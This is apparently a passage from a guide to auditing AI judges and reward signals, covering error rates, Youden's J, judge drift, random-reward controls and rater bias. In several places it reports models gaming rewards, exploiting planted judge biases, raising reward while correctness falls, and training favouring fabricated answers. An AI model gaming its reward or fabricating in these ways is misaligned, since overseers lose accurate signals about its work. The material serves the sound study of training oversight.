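Suppose the auditor labels 1,000 of the model's outputs and finds that 300 are wrong. The judge passes 120 of these and rejects 70 of the 700 correct ones. Its false positive rate is 120/300, or 0.40, and its false negative rate is 70/700, or 0.10. Youden's J is 1 − 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.50, so a correct output is 50 percentage points more likely to pass than a wrong one.

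With a sample this large, the 95% confidence interval for J runs from about 0.44 to 0.56. With 100 outputs in the same proportions, it would run from 0.31 to 0.69, which is too wide to detect anything but a drastic change later.

Labelling errors can matter as much as sample size. If 49 (16.4%) of the 300 outputs labelled wrong were actually right, a judge that passes nine right outputs in ten would pass about 44 of them. Only 76 of the 251 outputs that were really wrong would then have passed, giving a false positive rate of 0.30 and a J of 0.60.

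Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for J. This judge gives 810 correct verdicts out of 1,000, but a judge that passed everything would give 700 and have a J of zero. Checking only the answer key can also be misleading. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one run that rewarded majority answers, only 37% of the majority answers were right, yet 92% of the rewards were. Most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly received zero reward. Even a judge that gets 92% of rewards right could have a serious fault if right answers were rare and it rejected most of them.

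A single J for the whole sample can also hide large differences between easy and hard questions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without seeing the correct answers. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 even for the more capable judges, a J of 0.30. On hard reasoning questions in ordinary language, the judges did worse than chance, so J was negative and training on their verdicts would make the right answers less likely.

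This is partly because a judge without an answer key often solves the problem itself and compares the results. When a judge wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem, Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution 39.1% of the time.

### Compare the judge on another model's errors

A judge with a false positive rate of 40% may be lenient with every model, or it may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. To tell these apart, the auditor gives the judge 300 wrong outputs from a model with different training. If the judge passes only 45 of them (15%), the 25-point difference suggests shared error, provided the two sets of errors are equally hard to spot.

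That condition is difficult to meet. Zhou and colleagues compared judges only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, which keeps the difficulty of the questions similar. Even then, the errors differed. The weaker models tended to contradict themselves, while the stronger ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent solution. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge mentioned earlier, rejected 68% of the errors in mathematics answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

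Shared error may also explain part of the difference between these two results, because the judge and the stronger model are both Qwen models and the weaker model isn't. It is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because nearly all the judges, from several families, had more trouble with the stronger models' mistakes.

The comparison model should therefore be about as accurate as the policy, and the auditor should use only questions that both got wrong. Using several comparison models would be better still. The auditor can also ask the judge to answer the questions itself. If it makes the identical mistake on 80 of the 120 wrong outputs it passed, that is more direct evidence of shared error than the 25-point difference. (Pairing each claim with its opposite can reveal some shared errors without labels, but only a minimum.)

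### Repeat the audit as the model changes

J measures a judge's performance on the outputs of one version of the model. If the judge still rejects 10% of correct outputs later in training but now passes 75% of wrong ones, J has fallen from 0.50 to 0.15.

| Outputs | Wrong outputs passed | Right outputs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model, early in training | 120 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 0.50 |
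| This model, later in training | 225 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 0.15 |
| Another model | 45 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 0.75 |

The average reward has meanwhile risen from 0.750 to 0.855, although the model is right exactly as often as before.

The result for Qwen2.5-72B suggests that a decline of this size is realistic. J can't exceed the share of wrong outputs that a judge rejects, so it was at most 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's answers. However, that result compares two models rather than two stages of one model.

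Measurements from inside training runs are rarer. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run that rewarded majority answers, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the undeserved share of the credit the model gained for meeting new criteria rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. That share can also rise when the model runs out of criteria it can really meet, so it does not quite measure J.

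The audit has to be frequent enough to catch such changes. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. An auditor who tested the judge every 50 steps would have had at least one reading before the first exploit.

#### Self-play with outside labels

Outside labels are especially useful in self-play, where the judge changes along with the model. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, Huang, Du and Snoek (2026) trained a model to decide whether a caption matches an image. The same network plays three roles. The mutator alters one detail of a correct caption, such as changing "four divers" to "five divers". The verifier judges the altered caption and explains its verdict. The repairer uses the explanation to correct the caption, which the verifier then judges again.

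All the rewards depend on the verifier's verdicts. These have no outside check, and the verifier gets no reward for being right. The mutator earns a point when the verifier accepts the altered caption, and the repairer earns 0.8 points when the verifier accepts the repair.

The researchers checked the results against labels kept out of training. On a fixed set of captions, the verifier's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 83.6%. The share of exchanges in which the alteration was a real error, the verdicts were right and the repair was faithful rose from 40.8% to 64.2%. The verifier improved without feedback on whether its verdicts were right. The researchers attribute this to the weights it shares with the other two roles.

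The outside labels also show that more than a third of the exchanges still contained at least one mistake by the end, which the loop's own numbers don't reveal. Between steps 450 and 600, the share of repairs that the verifier accepted rose from 46.3% to 56.6%, while the model's average on three broader tests fell from 60.41 to 60.16. The audit reports accuracy but not the two error rates separately, so it doesn't give a J for the verifier.

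#### Raters whose judgement shifts

Human judges may also change during training, for reasons unrelated to the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for one such change. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about violence or self-harm, come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

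Suppose raters make 20% of their comparisons in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive reply. Their average preference for that reply then rises by 3 percentage points, say from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the supportive reply a reward advantage of 0.12. If the model was equally likely to write either reply before RLHF, the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, with k = 5, makes the supportive one 65% likely, so a 3-point shift in the raters' preferences can become a 15-point shift in the model's replies.

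Hiring more raters would not remove the shift if the new raters work under the same conditions. They might also add less information than the same number of independent raters would. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These numbers are all assumptions, and nobody has measured the effect. Most of the published evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot replies. The most direct of the hypothesis's five predictions is that a rater's preference for supportive replies grows as the rater sees more distressing material. Testing this requires records of individual raters' work, which outsiders can't get.

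A developer could run a simple version of this test by showing raters two kinds of comparison at both the start and the end of a shift: some with known right answers, and some between replies that are equally accurate but differ in emotional tone. A fall in J on the first kind would mean that raters had become less able to reject errors. A change on only the second kind would mean that their taste had shifted without affecting their accuracy.

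### Change the verdicts and rerun the training

The earlier measurements show how good the verdicts are and that one of them reached the weights. To find out whether the verdicts as a whole drive the improvement, the auditor can reverse a random share of them and train again. If r is the share reversed, the new value is:

new J = (1 − 2r) × old J

For a judge with a J of 0.50, reversing a quarter of the verdicts reduces J to 0.25, reversing half reduces it to zero, and reversing all makes it −0.50. As in the experiments with noisy rewards, learning should slow, stop and then reverse. If the scores rise by the same amount however many verdicts are reversed, something other than the verdicts is raising them.

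A separate run with coin flips as rewards measures how much scores rise without any information about correctness. It should use the same prompts, update rule and number of steps as the main run, and it should be repeated because results can vary widely. Mao and colleagues trained the most responsive version of OLMo-2 with random rewards eight times, starting from an accuracy of 13.5%. Four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for the large average gain of 26.8 points, so a single run could have shown a huge gain or almost none.

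The auditor should also run an untrained copy of the model through the same tests twice. Suppose training with the real verdicts raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the coin-flip runs average 76%, and the untrained copy scores 71% on its second test. Then one point of the ten-point gain is within measurement noise, and the real verdicts produced only four points more than coin flips did.

### How an untrained model can seem to improve

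An untrained copy is most useful when researchers track which individual problems a model has gained or lost the ability to solve. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B before and after three rounds of training and ran the same tests on a frozen copy. They found seven ways to reach a wrong conclusion.

| Fault in the measurement | What it seemed to show | What a better measurement showed |
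|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | The frozen model lost 9 problems and gained 6 | With many answers per problem, it lost 1 and gained none |
| Counting one success in 128 attempts as a new ability | The frozen model gained 7 of 25 problems it had never solved (28%) | All seven were single lucky answers |
| One length limit for every model | Distillation did the most damage | The student had copied its teacher's long style, and cut-off answers rose from 16.5% to 65.3% |
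| Too few test problems | Two self-training methods did equally well | A pilot with 112 problems recorded 24 changes, and the comparison needed about 249 per method |
| One training run | Majority voting did less damage than training on true answers | Across runs, majority voting lost between 0.55 and 1.53 problems for each one gained |
| A ten-prompt safety test | Self-training made the model refuse harmful requests less often, by 10 points | The drop disappeared with 50 prompts |
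| Measuring the frozen model's false gains once | Requiring two successes removed all false gains | The rate was 5.8% over 110 comparisons |

The first fault is surprising because the researchers had set the program to always pick the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time. In practice, the answer can depend on what other requests the server is processing at the same moment. When the researchers sent requests one at a time, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 in 200 to 4 in 200.

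To avoid these problems, Xu and colleagues combined eleven evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts at each problem, and used a statistical test to decide whether a trained model had really improved. They found no gains when they applied the test to the frozen model. Each experiment had started by testing the same untrained model, so the extra evaluations required no additional runs. Nine evaluations were enough for a stable estimate of the false gains, but four were not.

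They then compared several kinds of training on the same problems. In one, the model trained on its own answers that matched the majority answer. In another, it trained on its own answers that matched the true answer. A third used reinforcement learning and rewarded answers that matched the majority. A fourth used distillation, training the model on correct solutions written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b.

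The test included 22 competition problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation improved 8 to 11 of them in each of three runs. The self-training methods improved 0 to 2, and the self-training method that used true answers improved 2.

Self-training had a nearly perfect judge because it used the true answers, so a high J is evidently not enough to teach a model problems that it almost never solves. If a model succeeds five times in 1,408 attempts, its chance of even one success in eight tries is about 3%, so on training problems that hard the filter would almost never have a right answer to keep. Distillation avoids this because the teacher supplies the solution. It helped most, but nobody judged the student's own answers, so by the three questions it was influence only. A gain on hard problems therefore isn't evidence that a pipeline can reject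 the model's errors.

The experiment also found losses that average accuracy did not show. On 1,163 problems chosen because the untrained model was unsure of them, training on true answers raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model lost the ability to solve 106 of them. A frozen model tested the same number of times typically seemed to lose 8.

In the reinforcement-learning version, all three runs on the competition problems collapsed into endless repetition. Shortly before one run collapsed completely, the accuracy of the majority answers used as the reward had risen from 77.9% to 85.1%. An auditor who checked only those answers would have seen an improvement, so the model needs separate testing.

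The comparison is limited to about 270 training steps on one model, with low-rank updates, and the researchers ran the version with true answers only once on the competition problems. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference between distillation and self-training was not statistically significant. This amount of self-training did little for rarely solved problems, but longer training might do more.

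### Targets that nobody can label

The audit requires outputs that someone can reliably label right or wrong. Thoughtful people may disagree about whether a response treats a grieving user with care, for example, and without an agreed label, nobody can calculate a false positive rate.

Planting faults is a partial solution. Experienced counsellors could choose replies they all consider good and add a clearly hurtful sentence to half of them. The auditor would then count how many of the spoiled replies the judge accepts. A judge that misses many obvious faults is unlikely to catch subtle ones. A good result would be weaker evidence, because a trained model's own faults may be harder to see than the planted ones. The planted faults also need checking, since 17.6% of the untrained model's alterations in the caption experiment by Huang and colleagues failed to produce a valid error of the intended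 kind.

### Supervisors who see only the text

Sometimes a right answer exists but the judge lacks the resources to look for it. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives the example of a question about what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. A model that describes the conclusion is right if the study exists, but if there is no such study, the same description is a fabrication and an honest model would decline to answer.

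A supervisor who sees only the text provably can't teach a model to tell these cases apart if checking the answer takes more resources than the supervisor has. The supervisor sees the same words in both cases, so the reward and the expected update are also the same. If the supervisor also prefers a plausible answer to a refusal, training favours the fabrication. In the audit's terms, the verdict on such answers has a J of zero.

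The proof holds only where its assumption about the effort of checking holds. Mason and Anand apply it to checking answers while a model is in use, and exclude the preparation of training data, when an annotator may have as long as it takes to look for the study. The same reasoning should apply to any training judge that can't make the check, such as a rater with three minutes per answer. Their conclusion that the model must behave identically in both worlds also seems too strong. A model with a search tool could learn to decline when a search finds nothing, by training on questions that people can check, and then do the same when asked about Dr Yamamoto.

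A developer with a limited budget can choose which answers to check, but the model's stated confidence would be a bad guide. In Mason and Anand's study, the four model families reported more confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers. Mason and Anand instead used the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over possible next tokens. When they checked between 10% and 30% of answers, this method beat text-based methods by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. It failed for invented citations, where the relationship between entropy and error was reversed. Using entropy as a training reward could also make it unreliable, since training would then change the entropy directly, whether or not the answers improved.

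### What outsiders would need to know

People outside a company can test its released model, but they can't trace an error through its training, reverse the verdicts or run the coin-flip comparison. They can do much more with open models such as OLMo-2, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training.

For other models, outsiders depend on what the developer discloses. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Such a summary can show what influenced a model, but it may list preference comparisons without showing whether the model being trained wrote any of the answers, who judged them, or how often the judge was wrong.

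Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report the following about a judge and the training that used it:

- the judge's identity, version and settings
- its false positive and false negative rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training
- the reward from a trusted checker alongside the training reward
- comparisons with random rewards and with rewards for format alone
- results from repeated runs, from more than one model family and for individual problems

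Companies may not want to publish all of this, but publishing even the second item would be a large improvement. For GPT-6 Astra's cheating penalty, readers could use those rates to calculate the detector's J and check whether the penalty still worked after the model changed.
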